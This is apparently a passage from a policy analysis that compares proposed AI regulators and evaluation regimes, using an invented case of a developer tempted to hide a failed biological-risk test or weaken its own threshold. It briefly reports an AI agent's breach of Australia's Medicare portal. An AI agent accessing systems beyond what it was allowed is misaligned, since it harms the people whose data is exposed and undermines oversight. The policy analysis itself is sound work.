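Australia announced its own regulator on 10 November 2026, after the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties that the government plans to put into law. Companies would have to:

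- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

The AI Safety Institute, part of Australia's industry department, would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Institute would therefore be the most likely to discover the 58. The new regulator would decide how to respond and could impose "significant penalties", in the words of the ministers' statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

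The government has not yet set those penalties, the reporting deadlines or the threshold that brings a company within the law. It also hasn't defined a notifiable incident, but Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the term would include "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Answering dangerous questions correctly in a test isn't misaligned in that sense, so the failure might go unreported.

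Criminal law may not reach the case either. A review by government agencies suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from engaging in harmful conduct, but the model here has not done any harm. The review also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which would fit a secret release better. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though this recommendation is only that officials consider options for reform.

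A parliamentary committee has recommended details that the government's plan lacks. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings. The committee's final report calls for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). An evaluator with that access might see the score on the same Monday.

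The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. If Australia extended this protection to failed tests, companies would have less reason to hide them, which would raise p. But a regulator that could prove the failure only from the company's own report would have no usable evidence, which would lower e.

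Australia's small market is a further problem. If it provides 2% of the developer's business, waiting there costs only $10 million, so even a modest fine would make the developer wait. But almost no fine would make it wait in the United States too. The committee suggests that laboratories training abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would help if the larger countries in the network also had power to stop a release.

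### Which value decides

The table gives the values used above. The choice in each row is the one that leaves the developer with the most money.

| Design | p | e | S | Expected loss from a secret release | Cost of amending | Developer's choice | Deciding value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | 0.5 | 0.2 | $0 | $0 | $5m | Releases secretly | S |
| Industry authority | 0.8 | 0.5 | $100m | $40m | $60m | Releases secretly | S |
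| State law | 0.4 | 0.5 | $1m | $200,000 | $10m | Releases secretly | S |
| State law, penalty raised | 0.4 | 0.5 | $5bn | $1bn | $10m | Amends | A |
| Supervised SRO, immediate test changes | 0.9 | 0.7 | $1.5bn | $945m | $40m | Amends | A |
| Supervised SRO, no changes for tested models | 0.9 | 0.7 | $1.5bn | $945m | Not possible | Waits | A |
| EU regulator | 0.8 | 0.5 | $1.36bn | $544m | $680m in expected penalties | Waits in Europe | e |

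The results for the Accord and for current state law would hold even if p and e were quite different, because the penalties under both are zero or tiny.

The results for the two strongest designs are more fragile. The EU's penalties deter a secret release only while e stays above about 0.46, assuming the maximum fine plus a year's withdrawal. The SRO has a lower threshold and could still deter one if it acted on only 38% of the breaches it knew about. Neither body exists in a form that would let anyone measure e for an AI case.

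### Separating the standard, the tools and the evaluation

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose keeping AI companies' money out of standard-setting and leaving evaluation to independent institutions. The companies would pay for the shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that runs common AI benchmarks. On Lawfare's podcast, Nguyen said independent evaluation needs more voices from outside the laboratories and governments.

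In the invented case, an evaluator with guaranteed access to unreleased models would run the biological test itself and get the score of 58. The developer could pay for better testing software but couldn't change the threshold, because a separately funded group would own the threshold. The proposal therefore does very well on p and A.

The findings would be reported at three levels: a public rating, a confidential report to the laboratory, and classified details of the dangerous capability. A security agency could learn exactly what the model had done, while customers would learn only that it had failed. A small group of intelligence staff with security clearances would help make the tests more realistic but would not write them.

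The article doesn't give anyone the power to stop the release or punish the developer for it. If the bad public rating cost the developer $150 million in sales, it would still gain $350 million by going ahead. Adding the SRO's penalties would change the result, and the separation of functions would then close the amendment route that made the SRO fail. The two designs therefore work well together.

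Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also acknowledge that measurement is immature. They want the body to state that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test of a single model. The developer would quote this admission to argue that a score of 58 proves little, so the standard would have to specify that a failing score triggers the wait even when confidence in it is only provisional.

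### Federal standards with government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives the government a much larger role. Its paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, starts from the complaint that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The paper also says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

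ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. The standards would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Frameworks would have to address five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

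Government staff would check whether the developer follows its own framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy, and only it would impose penalties.

In the invented case, federal evaluators could test the model themselves and find the dangerous ability. A standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, could find the record of the failed test. The two checks complement each other because a new test doesn't show what the developer knew, and the developer's records don't reveal an ability that nobody tested for.

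The developer would argue that the test overstated the danger or that a filter had fixed the problem. ARI answers that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the release should stop until the dispute is settled. Under this rule the developer loses $8.3 million a day during the dispute, instead of profiting from the delay as it does under state law, so it has a strong reason to produce convincing evidence quickly.

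If a developer released the model anyway, senior officials could halt the release at once with an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A score of 58 might not meet that test, so the regulator would probably rely on its ordinary powers. ARI leaves the size of the penalties to Congress. If p were 0.9 and e were 0.7, the penalties would have to cost this developer more than about $794 million.

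The developer has less room to weaken its threshold by amendment, but it still has some. ARI says that new federal standards must never give the public a lower margin of safety than the previous ones, though better science could justify changing a technical requirement. If the federal threshold is 50, the developer can't raise its own to 60. But if the federal threshold is 60 and the developer had promised a stricter 50, it could apparently fall back to 60 the week its model failed.

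If private verifiers take over, the developer would choose one for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The developer could still pick a lenient verifier, but the assigned one would probably report the 58, and a marked disagreement would prompt a review.

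The blueprint's disclosure duties address a different danger, that models could improve too fast for the normal cycle of setting standards. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of a material change, on how far AI has automated their own research. The reports would include how much computing goes to autonomous work and what share of its output people check. These confidential reports wouldn't reveal a biological test score, but officials could use them to detect such rapid improvement.

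### What the stronger designs cost

A rule that can stop releases will sometimes stop a safe model. Suppose ten models a year fail the biological test and eight of them later prove harmless. If each delay costs the developer $500 million, those eight delays would cost $4 billion. Some of that money would go to rivals, so the loss to society would be smaller, but customers would also wait longer for better products.

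Staff shortages can turn a short delay into a long one. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submits four models a year and a team needs 30 days per model, one team can review about 12 of the 20. The other eight would be released without a complete review under a deadline like the one in OpenAI's proposal, or wait in a queue if there were no deadline. Hiring a second team would solve the problem in theory, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of its government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?"

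ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It expects that the government can keep deep expertise but may not be able to handle the volume of examinations, which is its main reason for allowing private verifiers later. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would pay for students' training in return for public service and restrict moves into the companies under review. Both plans would take several years to produce examiners, but the developer's rival launches in two weeks.

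A regulator with enough power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power against a company that officials dislike. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator that can pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), argues that people won't adopt AI widely if they don't trust it.

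Officials can use power arbitrarily even without such a regulator. ARI says the Trump administration already effectively runs an informal licensing scheme, preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A developer can challenge a decision under a published rule more easily than a private request from the White House. But court review is imperfect protection when developers are racing each other. If officials won an extension of an emergency order and a judge overturned it after two weeks, the developer would already have lost about $117 million.

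Elected governments can also weaken or abolish a regulator. Australia's Parliament recently passed a separate online safety law after raising the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The American ambassador objected to the burden on American companies, and the opposition leader promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*. An AI regulator that can impose large fines could face similar opposition. ARI's scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force a review of whether the scheme works, but it would also give developers a date by which to lobby against it.

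The British committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute to supply the evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result. Ministers answer to voters, so they have a better claim to choose the threshold than a developer does. But a minister who wanted this model released could raise the threshold to 60 just as the developer could.
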